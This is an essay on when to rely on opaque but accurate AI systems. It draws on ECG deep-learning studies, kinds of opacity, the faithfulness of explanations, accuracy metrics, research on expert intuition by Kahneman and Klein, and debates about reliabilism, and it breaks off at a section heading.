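# When to rely on AI systems that give correct answers without explanations

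## What it means to rely on an answer without reasons

A system is opaque if people cannot follow how it gets from input to output in a way that helps them judge the output. Many AI systems are opaque. They take in an X-ray, a heart tracing or a loan application and return a diagnosis, a risk score or a refusal, and often nobody, including the engineers who built them, can usefully explain why this input led to that answer. Some of these systems are still right very often. Experienced people can be opaque too. A nurse may sense that a patient is in trouble before she can say what gave it away, and psychologists were studying that kind of intuition long before today's AI. To rely on an answer is to act on it without working it out independently. Hospitals and banks now have to decide when they may rely on opaque systems in settings where a mistake can seriously harm someone.

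Lim, Schaefer and Savulescu (2026), in *Critical Engagement*, describe a typical case. A seriously ill patient sees a doctor, who types the symptoms into a computer and reports that an AI model recommends exploratory surgery. The patient asks how the model reached that recommendation. Neither the doctor nor the model's designers can say, but the doctor knows that the model is at least as accurate as the best doctors.

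The case is invented, but hospitals in Taiwan have tried something close to it. *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (Lin, Liu, Tsai and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial with 39 physicians and 15,965 patients. A deep-learning model (a neural network, which turns an input into an output through many layers of learned numbers) read patients' electrocardiograms, or ECGs, which are recordings of the heart's electrical activity. When the model predicted a high risk of death, the doctor received a warning. According to The Educated Patient's *ECG Alerts Powered by AI Could Reduce Deadly Cardiac Events*, the warning was that the ECG indicated a high risk of mortality and the doctor should "intensively attend to the patient's conditions". It included no reason. Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients in the alert group had died, against 4.3% of those who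 received ordinary care.

### Three questions inside "why?"

A patient who asks why the model recommends surgery could be asking at least three things. She may want to know how the model computed its answer, including which details of her record pushed it towards surgery. She may want to know what makes the answer true, if it is true, which would mean learning what in her body calls for an operation. Or she may want to know what justifies acting on the answer. "The model was right in 950 of the last 1,000 cases like yours" reasonably answers the third question, but not the first two.

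Philosophers drew part of this distinction well before machine learning. In *Aspects of Scientific Explanation* (1965), Carl Hempel separated questions that seek an explanation from questions that seek reasons for belief. Someone who asks why the planets move in ellipses already accepts that they do and wants an explanation. Someone who hears "he must have died of a heart attack" and asks why usually wants evidence. Hempel held that an adequate explanation of a fact also supplies potential grounds for believing it. But grounds for believing a fact don't always explain it. If a forecaster with a good record predicts that a hurricane will turn out to sea, that record is a reason to believe the prediction but doesn't explain the turn.

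With AI, it is easy to confuse a request for a causal explanation with a request for a justification. Müller (2025), in *Deep opacity in AI*, argues that people who ask why a computer rejected their credit card application want a justification as well as a causal explanation, and that they worry the system used the wrong criteria.

A recent study of sudden cardiac death shows how much the three answers can differ. In *An ECG biomarker for sudden cardiac death discovered with deep learning*, Obermeyer, Schubert and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to predict sudden cardiac death within a year, using ECGs from a Swedish region linked to death certificates. Their main test used data from 35,417 patients, which they locked away before any analysis and did not open until the journal had provisionally accepted the paper. The 2.2% of patients whom the model ranked riskiest had an annual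 sudden cardiac death rate of 7.0%, compared with 4.6% among patients whom the standard ultrasound measure marks as high-risk. This is good evidence for taking the model's warnings seriously, even without knowing what the network had detected.

To get such an account, the researchers trained a second network to redraw a low-risk patient's ECG, step by step, until the first network scored it as high-risk. Many of the changes were familiar to cardiologists, but a subtle slurring in a single lead (one of the several electrical views that make up an ECG) was new to the medical literature, according to Scientific American's *AI found a hidden heart-risk signal in 100-year-old ECG technology*. This partly explains the first network's computation, but the cause in the heart is much less settled. Scans of some high-risk patients showed diffuse scarring that would fit the pattern, but Obermeyer calls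 the link preliminary, and no biopsies have confirmed it.

Whether relying on the score is justified depends on what it is used for. Obermeyer would not tell anyone to have a defibrillator implanted based on the score, but he told Scientific American that "you don't have to believe the AI at all" to use it to choose people for further tests.

### A tested system and an explained answer

Test results describe how a system performs over many cases, while an explanation of an output concerns only that case. A user can have either without the other.

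The Taiwanese trial is evidence that the alerts reduced deaths, but Lin and colleagues write that precisely how they did so still needs to be worked out. The hazard ratio, which compares the rate of death with and without alerts, was 0.83, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.70 to 0.99, so the benefit was only just statistically significant. The trial also tested the alerts together with whatever the doctors did after receiving them. It supports sending such alerts in similar hospitals, but it does not show that any particular alert was correct.

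Lim and colleagues illustrate explanation without evidence with a patient called Hal, an example from earlier work by Muralidharan and others. An AI recommends palliative care over chemotherapy for Hal, and an explanation tool indicates that the recommendation relied heavily on his liking badminton. Even if the tool is right, Hal cannot tell whether badminton is a proxy for something medically relevant or reflects a bias in the training data, and he has learned nothing about how often the AI is correct.

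Sometimes, though, an explanation does help someone judge an answer. In another of their cases, a doctor finds that a model relied partly on her patient's ethnicity. She investigates, discovers a genetic risk she had overlooked, and changes her mind. She could equally have found that the association was a mistake, which would have given her grounds to overrule a model that is right 95% of the time. The 95% figure could not have given her those grounds, because it does not identify the cases the model gets wrong.

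### What makes a system opaque

People call a system a black box for different reasons, and the remedies differ too. *Data over dialogue* (2025), a chapter on medical AI, presents Jenna Burrell's typology, which distinguishes deliberate concealment, a user's lack of technical knowledge, and a mismatch between human reasoning and calculation over huge numbers of variables.

When a system is opaque because its owner keeps the reasons secret, the owner can fix that by disclosing them. Müller uses the term "shallow opacity" for a case like this, in which a bank could find out why its system turned a customer down but does not say. People who lack the training to understand a system can take a course or call someone who has taken one. Neither disclosure nor training removes the opacity that comes from complexity. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*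 (2026) points out that even people with the competence to understand a machine may find it infeasible in practice, because the model has too many connections and weights for anyone to go through.

The Taiwanese system is both partly secret and hard to interpret. Its developers published the training code but kept the model's weights, the numbers it learned, proprietary. Releasing the weights would end the secrecy, but a cardiologist or an engineer still couldn't usefully trace how they turn a heartbeat into a risk of death. It would, however, let outsiders test the model, which would add to the evidence about it even if it explained little. When Obermeyer and colleagues also withheld their weights, a reviewer complained in the journal's *Peer Review File* that the work would be hard to reproduce.

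Opacity is also relative to a person. Müller quotes Paul Humphreys, who defines a process as opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know all of its "epistemically relevant elements", roughly the parts that bear on what to believe. In a later version by Durán and Formanek, a process is opaque to a person who cannot access and survey every step of the justification. On either definition, the same model can be opaque to a nurse and less so to its developer. Müller adds an extreme case, "deep opacity", which no expert could remove even with the best efforts.

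All of this concerns how a finished model gets from input to output. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) distinguishes that problem from the difficulty of understanding how training produced the model. A doctor reading a model's recommendation mostly faces the first problem. In the hard cases it comes from the model's complexity, since secrecy could be solved by disclosing how the model works.

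### Readable models and after-the-fact explanations

One way to know how an answer came about is to use a readable model, simple enough for a person to follow its calculation directly. Researchers often call such models "interpretable". The usual example is a linear model, which multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results.

The alternative is to keep the opaque system and add a post hoc explanation, an account of the output produced afterwards by a second method or by the system itself. LIME, the tool in Hal's case, fits a simple equation that imitates the opaque model for similar inputs. Saliency maps highlight the parts of an image or tracing that most influenced the output. *Deep Learning Applied to 12-Lead ECGs*, a 2026 review, lists several more methods and describes the worry behind them, that a physician may hesitate to act on a prediction when she cannot tell whether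 the model relied on real features of the heart or on an artefact of the data.

An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes what produced the output. With a readable model, the calculation is itself the explanation, but an after-the-fact explanation can be partly or wholly wrong. The slurred ECG lead is a mild example of a partly wrong one. In their replies to reviewers, Obermeyer and colleagues report that the model's predictive power seems to spread broadly across the leads, even though the signal a human can see is concentrated in one. A cardiologist who learned to spot the slurring would have learned something real about the model, but not everything it uses.

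An explanation can be faithful to how a model reached its answer and still make no sense. Lim and colleagues imagine inspecting a model and finding that it recommends palliative care because of the patient's yoghurt consumption, the number of plants in the hospital and the climate of the patient's early childhood. A plausible defence of a recommendation is also not the same as an explanation of it. A language model could write persuasive reasons for a recommendation that another system made on quite different grounds. Lim and colleagues compare this to a doctor who hires a skilled rhetorician to justify all her decisions, which would give a sensible patient little reason to trust her more.

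### What "accurate" can mean

The doctor in the opening case knows that her model is accurate. That could mean several things, and the numbers from one study show how they differ. Obermeyer and colleagues ran their model, unchanged, on 251,858 ECGs from a health system in San Diego. This was validation, which means testing a system on cases it did not train on and comparing its answers with known outcomes. The outcome was a dangerous heart rhythm within a year. Its base rate, or how common it was among everyone tested, was 3.8%. Among the 2.2% of ECGs that the model scored as riskiest, the rate was 29.1%. Scaled to 10,000 ECGs and rounded, the results are as follows.

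| | Dangerous rhythm within a year | None on record | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 64 | 156 | 220 |
| Not flagged | 316 | 9,464 | 9,780 |
| Total | 380 | 9,620 | 10,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of real cases that a system flags, here 64 of 380, or about 17%. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it does not flag, here 9,464 of 9,620, or about 98%. Both figures depend on where somebody set the cut-off, because flagging more people would raise sensitivity and lower specificity.

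Reliability, the share of all outputs that are correct, is 95.3%, but a system that never flagged anybody would score 96.2%. The model is still informative, because a patient with a flagged ECG has more than seven times the average risk, which the reliability figure doesn't show. The base rate also affects how likely a flag is to be right. If the outcome were ten times rarer, and sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, only about 4% of flags would be right instead of 29%.

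Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the actual rate of correct answers. If a risk score is well calibrated, about one in ten patients assigned a 10% risk go on to have the outcome. A model can rank patients well and still get these percentages badly wrong. The Obermeyer paper included a calibration assessment only after a reviewer said that it would matter for clinical use.

Distribution shift is a difference between the cases on which developers built or tested a system and the cases on which it is now used. At the same predicted risk, patients in San Diego were six times as likely as patients in Sweden to have a dangerous heart rhythm on record. Obermeyer and colleagues suspect that American hospitals catch more of these rhythms because they have financial incentives to measure and document them. The difference would then lie more in record-keeping than in patients' hearts,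 but a California hospital that assumed the Swedish rates would still have greatly underestimated how often its patients had such a rhythm on record.

### Who is asking

A hospital that deploys a system makes one decision for thousands of patients, so the system's average results are directly relevant to that decision. The hospital can run a validation study, set the cut-off, count deaths and false alarms, and switch the system off if the results turn bad.

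Lim and colleagues imagine a doctor who favours one treatment for a patient while an opaque model with a better record than hers recommends another. If she keeps to her own view, she knowingly chooses the treatment with the worse expected outcome. If she defers, she overrides her judgement without learning what was wrong with it, and she may later have to account for the decision by citing little more than the model's recommendation. Looking at the evidence again may not help her. *Artificial intelligence-enhanced electrocardiography for predicting mortality and major adverse cardiovascular events*, a review of 13 studies, reports that several models found elevated risk in patients whose ECGs doctors had read as normal. How much this should trouble her presumably depends on what the model recommends, since needless surgery is far worse than the time lost to a needless second look at a patient.

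The patient, or the applicant whom the bank turned down, usually did not choose the system and cannot test it. She may want to give informed consent, find out whether the decision rests on a mistake about her, or challenge it. European data protection law gives her some claim to an explanation, though scholars dispute how much. She also has the most reason to care whether the system is wrong in her case, and she cannot learn that from its average accuracy.

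## What studies of expert intuition found

Two groups of psychologists have studied how well experts' unexplained judgements turn out. Researchers in naturalistic decision making, such as Gary Klein, interview and observe experienced people who decide in real settings, under time pressure and uncertainty, and tend to be impressed by their judgement. Researchers in the "heuristics and biases" tradition, such as Daniel Kahneman, look for systematic errors in intuitive thinking and usually find them. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Kahneman and Klein compared their views and were surprised to find that they mostly agreed about when an expert's intuition deserves trust.

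### How fire commanders decide

Klein's research on expert intuition began with a 1985 study for the US Army. In *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988) interviewed 26 fire officers, who averaged 23 years' experience, about 32 difficult incidents. Each officer first told the whole story without interruption. The interviewers then built a timeline and asked, for every point at which the officer could have acted differently, what the options had been and why the officer had chosen one.

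At 127 of the 156 decision points, the commanders recognised the situation as a familiar type and did what usually works in such situations. They compared options side by side in fewer than 12% of cases, although the researchers had expected to hear about them weighing a couple of options against each other. The commanders estimated that about 78% of the decisions took less than a minute, and they generally didn't feel that they had been making decisions at all.

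Klein and his co-authors called their account of this the recognition-primed decision model. A commander arrives and notices cues, such as the colour of the smoke or a spongy feel in the roof. He recognises a pattern built up over hundreds of earlier fires, so he expects certain things to happen next and thinks of a usual way of dealing with them. He considers only that action and, if there is time, imagines carrying it out to see whether it would work. If it would, he gives the order. If he spots a problem, he adjusts the plan, and if he can't fix the problem, he imagines the next most typical action instead. According to Klein's web page *Recognition-Primed Decision Model*, the model's most important claim is that experience can make the first option a person thinks of a plausible one.

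One commander's rescue of a woman who had jumped from a highway overpass shows the whole sequence. She was dangling, barely conscious, from the metal supports of a road sign while two firefighters held her arms and legs. The commander first thought of the standard rescue harness, but it attaches from the front and she was face down. He imagined turning her over and saw that this would endanger her and his crew. Next he thought of a rescue strap, but it had the same drawback. He then thought of a different way to use the strap, but it was too complicated to talk the crew through. Finally he remembered the belt that firefighters use to clip themselves to ladders. It buckles from behind, so he called for one. He did all this in less than a minute and never compared two options with each other.

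The belt was made to fit over a firefighter's heavy coat, so she slipped out of it. Luckily, a ladder crew below caught her. The commander realised only afterwards that a plain rope would have been better. The process had quickly given him something workable to try, which is about all the model predicts it will do.

Sometimes the useful signal is that a situation doesn't fit any familiar pattern. Another officer led his crew into a burning house and sprayed water on what looked like the heart of the fire, at the back of the building. The water had less effect than it should have, and the house was getting very hot and oddly quiet. He didn't know what was happening, but he ordered everyone out, and within a minute the floor collapsed. The fire had been in the basement. The officer attributed his decision to a "sixth sense". Klein and colleagues think he was reacting to a mismatch, because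 the heat, the quiet and the weak effect of the water didn't fit the kind of fire he thought he was fighting. Their explanation is sensible, but it was made after the fact, and nobody can now check whether it describes what actually led to his decision.

The researchers studied how commanders decide and did not try to assess whether the decisions were correct, though they came across errors of judgement in some of the incidents. One incident provided some evidence of how commanders decide when they lack relevant experience. A fire at an oil pumping station burned for almost a week and was unlike anything the local officers had dealt with. The officers deliberated over 8 of 22 decisions, nearly always as a group, compared with 10 of 134 in the other incidents, and eventually brought in consultants.

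### Intuition as recognition

The fire commanders resembled chess masters, whom psychologists had been studying since the 1940s. Adriaan de Groot found that grandmasters usually see the most promising moves straight away, while mediocre players often don't consider them at all. William Chase and Herbert Simon later estimated that a master can recognise 50,000 to 100,000 patterns of pieces on sight.

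Simon defined intuition in 1992 as "nothing more and nothing less than recognition," a definition Kahneman and Klein both accept. A situation provides a cue, the cue gives the expert access to information stored in memory, and that information provides the answer. On this view, a nurse who senses that a baby is gravely ill is doing much the same thing as someone who notices that a friend looks tired. People can recognize things without being able to explain how, as when a small child tells a dog from a cat.

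Defining intuition as pattern recognition makes it less mysterious. It also implies that intuition has limits, because people can recognise a pattern only if one exists and they have had the chance to learn it.

### Nurses who noticed infection early

The best-known case of an expert who knows something without knowing how comes from neonatal intensive care. Beth Crandall and Karen Getchell-Reiter (1993) studied nurses who could detect life-threatening infections in premature and sick newborns before blood tests came back positive. When the researchers asked how they did it, the nurses at first couldn't say.

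Asking "how do you know?" was probably the wrong approach. In the critical decision method, an interview method that Klein's group had developed, the nurse begins by telling the story of one particular baby. The interviewer builds a timeline, and together they work out what the nurse could see at each point and what she made of it. Klein, Pliske and colleagues (2004) explain in *Problem detection* that interviewers ask which information people remember using and avoid asking why they reached a judgement.

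They also retell one of the incidents, in which an experienced nurse supervising a trainee walked past an incubator near the end of a shift and noticed the baby. Its colour was off, its skin was mottled and its belly was slightly rounded. The chart showed an unstable temperature, and a heel pricked for a blood sample several minutes earlier was still bleeding. The trainee had access to the same signs. She thought the baby seemed sleepy, and she had noticed its temperature falling over four readings and turned up the heat in the incubator each time. The experienced nurse saw an infection and fetched a doctor, who started antibiotics at once and ordered cultures.

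The researchers compiled a list of cues and patterns from incidents like this. Some had not yet appeared in the nursing or medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Crandall and a colleague then confirmed the findings with nurses at a different hospital and wrote a course to teach new nurses the early signs. Kahneman and Klein say the course spread widely through the profession. So the nurses had real knowledge that they couldn't at first put into words, and careful interviewing got at least part of it out.

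It is harder to say how good their intuition was. *The Design, Development, and Application of Cognitive Task Analysis Methods* (Militello, 2026) reports that an independent group of nurses judged the findings accurate, useful and specific. But agreement among nurses is weaker evidence than a comparison with what happened to the babies. Interviews about remembered incidents also can't give a rate of correct hunches, because nobody counts the times a nurse worried about a baby who turned out to be healthy.

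In a related study, *A Cognitive Task Analysis of NICU Nurses' Patient Assessment Skills*, Militello (1995) asked nurses about necrotising enterocolitis, a disease in which part of a newborn's bowel dies. She asked for one case they had suspected correctly, one false alarm, and one they had missed or taken for something else. Textbooks tended to list the signs without separating early ones from late ones, which didn't help much because most babies in intensive care show some of the early signs at some point. The nurses had learned to look for combinations. One or two early gut signs, such as a growing belly, made them watch more closely. If signs of infection appeared as well, they usually called a doctor or the nurse in charge. They treated a hard or discoloured belly as an emergency.

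Militello expected the 14 nurses whom managers had nominated as experts to assess babies differently from five less experienced nurses, but she found few differences. She suggests that two years on the job may be enough to learn the skill. Managers' nominations may also not reflect skill very well, though it is hard to tell with five nurses in the comparison group.

A later project tested recognition directly, this time with doctors. A team at Cincinnati Children's Hospital used the same kind of interviews to find the cues that doctors use for sepsis, a dangerous bodily response to infection, and built them into simulated cases. For example, they wrapped a mannequin's hands and feet in ice to imitate poor circulation. Before the hospital adopted the cases for training, 18 doctors worked through three sepsis cases each. Militello reports that they recognised sepsis in 19 of the 54 simulations.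 Experts had 2.6 times the odds of recognising it that novices had, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.5 to 13.8, which is consistent with a large advantage for experts or with none. Faculty later had the encouraging impression that residents who took the training became better at spotting sepsis.

### Clinicians against formulas

Kahneman's account starts with a 1954 review by the psychologist Paul Meehl. It covered about 20 studies that compared human forecasts, mostly by clinical psychologists, with those of simple statistical formulas. The outcomes being forecast ranged from success at college to violence. The formulas were more accurate in almost every case, even though they used only part of the information the clinicians had.

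Lewis Goldberg found something stranger in 1970. He gave 29 clinicians personality-test profiles from a pool of 861 patients and asked them to judge which patients were psychotic and which were neurotic. Each profile had 11 scores. For every clinician, Goldberg worked out the weights that best reproduced that person's judgements, which amounts to writing

judgement = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₁x₁₁ + remainder,

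where the x's are the scores and the w's are the clinician's apparent weights. He then dropped the remainder and used the weighted sum alone to judge new patients. These imitations of the clinicians were almost always more accurate than the clinicians themselves.

The part of the experts' judgements that a weighted sum didn't capture contained any subtle insight they had, but also inconsistency, since people often judge the same case differently on different days. Leaving this part out improved accuracy, so the inconsistency must have done more harm than the insight did good. Natalia Karelaia and Robin Hogarth later found the same effect in a meta-analysis covering many kinds of judgement.

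The broadest comparison came in 2000, when William Grove and colleagues gathered 136 studies, mostly from clinical psychology and medicine. The studies compared clinicians' predictions with those made by a formula or fixed rule. The formulas and rules did better in 63 studies, the clinicians did better in 8, and there was no difference in the other 65. Formulas had a large advantage in diagnosing throat infections and predicting suicide attempts, among other tasks.

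The formulas were often wrong, but less often than the clinicians. Kahneman and Klein think this was because the available cues were weak, not because clinicians were bad at their jobs or overlooked strong, obvious cues. Statistical analysis is better than people at finding faint regularities, and a formula weighs them the same way every time.

### The two conditions

Some professionals have remarkable intuition, while others make less accurate judgments than a formula that computes a weighted sum. Kahneman and Klein explain the difference by proposing two conditions that must both hold before skilled intuition can develop.

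Experts can develop reliable intuition only if their environment is regular enough. "Conditions for Intuitive Expertise", by Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, calls an environment high-validity if there are stable links between identifiable cues and what happens next. A burning building probably gives some warning before it collapses, and a baby probably shows some sign before an infection becomes obvious. Share prices are different, because if public information reliably showed that a price was about to rise, buyers would already have pushed it up. The paper says long-range political forecasts also fail the condition. Philip Tetlock found that highly educated experts were no better at them than untrained people who read newspapers.

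A high-validity environment can still be uncertain. Poker counts as one because a skilled player can learn to recognise good bets, even though players lose many hands.

The expert also needs an adequate opportunity to learn the regularities, which means long practice with quick and clear feedback. An experienced fire commander has had that practice with house fires, but might have no useful intuition about a fire in a skyscraper with damaged heat shielding around its steel. Such a fire also follows regular physical laws, but hardly anyone has had a chance to practise on one.

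Kahneman and Klein found support in an earlier review by James Shanteau (1992), who sorted professions by whether research showed real expertise in them.

| Research found | Professions |
|---|---|
| Good performance | Livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, soil judges, chess masters, physicists, mathematicians, accountants, grain inspectors, photo interpreters, insurance analysts |
| Poor performance | Stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, college admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors, intelligence analysts |
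| Some of each | Nurses, physicians, auditors |

Shanteau concluded that the successful groups had several things in common, including predictable outcomes, plenty of experience and good feedback. He also thought it helped to judge things that don't change, such as soil samples.

### Skill that covers only part of a job

Nurses, physicians and auditors are in the last row because they are good at some of their tasks and poor at others. Kahneman and Klein call this "fractionated expertise" and believe it is the rule. An auditor may be reliable on unpaid invoices but much less so on signs of fraud. Weather forecasters predict ordinary temperatures and rain better than hail. A financial analyst may be a good judge of whether a company will do well but not of whether its shares are underpriced.

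People usually decide to trust a person or a profession, but the two conditions apply to a task. This distinction helps explain why several of the formulas' biggest wins in Grove's collection were in medicine, which Kahneman and Klein describe as a fairly high-validity environment. Medicine includes many tasks, and they differ in how well they meet the conditions. A nurse who has watched hundreds of newborns and seen their test results has had a good chance to learn to spot infection. A psychiatrist who predicts how long a patient will stay in hospital may be working with much weaker cues.

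Being skilled at only part of a job also leads to overconfidence. Psychotherapists, for example, get ample feedback on how patients respond in the short term, which can support real skill. Feedback on their long-term predictions is late, sparse and ambiguous, so their justified confidence about short-term responses can easily extend to those predictions. Neither the professional nor an observer can easily tell which judgments are skilled.

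### When feedback teaches the wrong lesson

Feedback can be plentiful and still misleading. Hogarth calls settings where this happens wicked environments. One of his examples, taken from the physician Lewis Thomas, is an early 20th-century doctor who seemed able to sense which patients on a ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling patients' tongues, but he didn't wash his hands, so he spread the disease to the patients he had picked out, and their illnesses seemed to confirm his hunches.

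The doctor's correct predictions were worthless as evidence of skill because the predictions were helping to bring about the outcomes. His record would still have impressed anyone who counted them, and he must have become surer the more he practised. The neonatal nurses' correct hunches were better evidence, because a hunch can lead a doctor to order a blood test but can't make the test come back positive.

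### Why confidence is a poor guide

Experts can't reliably tell which of their intuitions to trust by how confident they feel. As a young man, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army, using field tests and an interview. He felt strongly that he knew each candidate and could predict how they would do. Statistics from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value, but he still felt convinced after learning this. He named this the illusion of validity.

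Kahneman and Klein explain that people's confidence often depends on how well their information fits together, whatever its quality. Several weak facts that all support the same conclusion make a coherent story, and the story feels true. Wrong intuitions also come to mind in the same way as right ones. For example, if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, most people immediately think that the ball costs 10 cents. It costs 5 cents, and checking takes seconds, yet about half of the students tested at places like MIT and Harvard gave the wrong answer.

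Klein's experts seem less prone to this. Weather forecasters and engineers tend to refuse questions outside their competence, perhaps because they get clear feedback and face consequences for their errors. The officer in the house with the basement fire also knew something was wrong, but he had noticed something odd about the fire. Kahneman and Klein distinguish this from noticing something odd about one's own judgement, which even experts seem to do badly.

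### How far to trust the evidence

The two traditions disagreed partly because they measured different things. Naturalistic researchers usually pick their experts by reputation. For example, they count a fire captain as an expert if colleagues say a fire would have spread less had that captain been there. This can separate the best people in a trade from mediocre ones, but it can't show whether the best perform well. Researchers in Meehl's tradition compare professionals with a formula that makes the best possible use of the data, which is a much harder standard. A clinician could easily outperform every novice but do worse than the formula, in which case both traditions' conclusions about her would be correct.

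The interviews also have weaknesses. People misremember, and experiments have shown that they can be sincerely wrong about why they did something. Klein and colleagues did not formally check whether two people would code the same fire incident the same way, and they sometimes had to suggest the alternatives that a commander hadn't considered. To their credit, they first pressed officers for signs of deliberate comparison, which should have counted against their own model. Militello cites work in which people told the same story again three and five months later. The accounts are therefore stable, but a person can also repeat a mistaken story. In *Problem detection*, Klein and colleagues treat such accounts only as a source of hypotheses, which seems about right.

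Statistical comparisons produce firmer numbers, but they require many similar cases and an outcome that someone can score, so nobody could run one on the overpass rescue. Laboratory experiments offer even more control, but often by giving people unfamiliar puzzles they have had no chance to become skilled at. Writing for the website Edge, Kahneman praised Klein for building theories from what he saw in the field, whereas most psychologists build theirs to fit effects they have "bottled" in a laboratory. He also thought Klein was somewhat biased in favour of raw intuition.

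Specialists largely accept the two conditions. *Expertise in Decision Making*, a later review by Larrick and Feiler, describes a clear consensus that such expertise exists but emerges only under conditions that researchers can specify. That consensus doesn't test the conditions, though, and applying them risks circular reasoning. Kahneman and Klein admit that the validity of an environment can be hard to determine, and that Tetlock's result was not obvious beforehand. They then take the experts' consistent failure as a sign that long-range political forecasting is impossible. If failure always counts as proof that the environment was unpredictable, no result could refute the theory. To use the conditions properly, someone has to judge how predictable a task is on other grounds before looking at how the experts did.

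It can be difficult for an outsider to judge how predictable an environment is. Klein and colleagues argue that what counts as a cue depends partly on what a person already knows. For example, the trainee took the baby's falling temperature to mean that the baby was cold, while her supervisor took it to mean that the baby was sick. The literature lacked some of the signs that the neonatal nurses used, so anyone relying on textbooks would have thought infection harder to predict than it was.

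### What the test leaves out

Kahneman and Klein advise anyone evaluating a judgement, their own or someone else's, to consider the environment in which it was made and the judge's history of learning the rules of that environment. They don't require the judge to be able to explain the judgement. A neonatal nurse who can't say why a baby worries her meets their criteria if she has seen enough sick babies and found out what happened to them. The young Kahneman doesn't meet them, though he could presumably have said a good deal about every officer candidate he assessed.

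Reasons were still useful to the nurses. The cues from the interviews made it possible to teach beginners. The nurse at the incubator also gave the doctor a list of symptoms he could check for himself, and he acted at once. But the nurses had been detecting infections before any researcher helped them describe the cues, and describing them didn't make those earlier judgements more accurate.

"History" in this test means a history of practice and feedback, not a record of how often someone was right. Kahneman and Klein say that with valid cues and good feedback, skill will eventually develop in people with enough talent, so a particular nurse could meet both conditions and still be poor at spotting infection. The only way to find out is to write down her hunches about all the babies, including those she isn't worried about, before the blood results arrive, and then compare the two.

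## Whether a good record can justify belief without reasons

Suppose the nurse keeps such a list for a year, and nine in ten of the babies she marked as infected turn out to be infected. She still can't say what she notices, so a doctor who hears her next warning can go by her record but not by any reasons. People who rely on opaque AI systems are in much the same position as the doctor. Philosophers have argued since the late 1970s about whether a belief can be justified by a good record without reasons.

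### Justification as reliability

A justified belief is, roughly, one that is proper to hold, even if it later proves false. Goldman (1979), in *What Is Justified Belief?*, dropped the assumption, often made by earlier philosophers, that anyone with a justified belief could state the justification. He observed that wishful thinking, guesswork, hasty generalisation and other ways of forming beliefs that nearly everyone considers bad often lead to error, while perception, memory and good reasoning mostly lead to truth. He concluded that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process, meaning one that tends to produce true beliefs. This theory is called process reliabilism.

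The process doesn't have to be perfect, and Goldman thought the ordinary idea of justification was too vague to set a minimum success rate. The believer also doesn't have to know that the process is reliable. Someone may learn a fact from excellent evidence and later forget the evidence. She can no longer defend the belief, but Goldman held that it is still justified.

He treats reasoning a little differently, because even flawless reasoning can lead to false conclusions if its premises are false. It only needs to be conditionally reliable, meaning that its conclusions are mostly true when its premises are, but the premises must themselves be justified. Similarly, an excellent program for calculating drug doses can still give a dangerous answer if someone types in the wrong weight.

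Richard Feldman's bird-watching example, which he and Earl Conee use in *Internalism Defended*, shows what reliabilists and their opponents disagree about. An expert and a novice get equally good looks at a woodpecker, and both come to believe that it is one. Only the expert's belief is justified. A reliabilist would say this is because the expert's way of identifying woodpeckers usually works, while the novice is guessing. Feldman and Conee are internalists, who think that whatever justifies a belief must lie within the believer's mind. They point to the expert's well-founded beliefs about what woodpeckers look like. Both explanations work because the expert has both a reliable method and good evidence.

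Beddor (2026), in the survey *Reliabilism and its Rivals*, counts the tie between justification and truth among reliabilism's main attractions. People who form beliefs by reliable processes will mostly believe true things, whereas someone who faithfully follows misleading evidence can be wrong nearly every time.

Success can come about in the wrong way, though. Goldman considers a world where a kindly demon makes wishes come true, so that wishful thinking is reliable. One of his suggestions is to judge reliability only in environments that nobody has deliberately arranged to fit people's beliefs. That would exclude the demon's world but not the case of the typhoid doctor, who accidentally made his own predictions come true.

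### Norman and Truetemp

The best-known argument that reliability isn't enough to justify a belief is Laurence BonJour's, from 1980. BonJour imagined Norman, who is completely reliable as a clairvoyant about certain subjects but has no evidence for or against the existence of such a power or his having it. One day Norman's clairvoyance leads him to believe, correctly, that the President is in New York City. He has no other evidence about where the President is. BonJour thought it irrational and irresponsible of Norman to believe this, because from Norman's own point of view it is an accident that he is right.

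Keith Lehrer added a similar case in 1990. A surgeon secretly implants a device in Mr Truetemp's head that measures the temperature and gives him accurate thoughts about it. Truetemp is slightly puzzled that he thinks about the temperature so much, but he never checks a thermometer. He now thinks it is 104 degrees, and it is. Lehrer denies that Truetemp knows this, because Truetemp has no idea that such thoughts are reliable.

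Reliabilists have several replies. Goldman's 1979 paper already also required that the believer have no other reliable process available that would have led him to give up the belief. Goldman later argued that Norman fails this condition, because he could have reasoned that if people had clairvoyant powers, somebody would probably have found evidence of them by now, and he should have become suspicious. This is plausible about clairvoyance, but BonJour can change the story so that Norman lacks the general knowledge he would need to reason this way.

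Jack Lyons instead holds that a spontaneous belief is justified only if it comes from a system that developed through a combination of learning and inborn constraints. Beliefs that come from an implanted device, or from a power that appears from nowhere, are therefore unjustified. The nurses' ability would presumably meet his condition, which is close to Kahneman and Klein's requirement that an expert have a history of practice and feedback.

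Buijsman (2023) summarises a compromise by Juan Comesaña in *Over What Range Should Reliabilists Measure Reliability?* On this view, a justified belief must rest on evidence, and forming that belief on that kind of evidence must be reliable. Norman seems to have no evidence, so his belief isn't justified. Beddor is cautiously optimistic about combining evidentialism and reliabilism in this way. Reliabilists could instead deny that Norman has done anything wrong. In *BonJour, Externalism and the Regress Problem*, Zalabardo argues that BonJour's case against reliabilism depends on a highly questionable idea of what responsible believing requires.

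The dispute remains open, but most of these replies require something more than reliability. A hospital would be taking a risk if it assumed that a system's reliability is enough to justify believing its answers even when nobody has checked that reliability.

### Being reliable and having evidence of it

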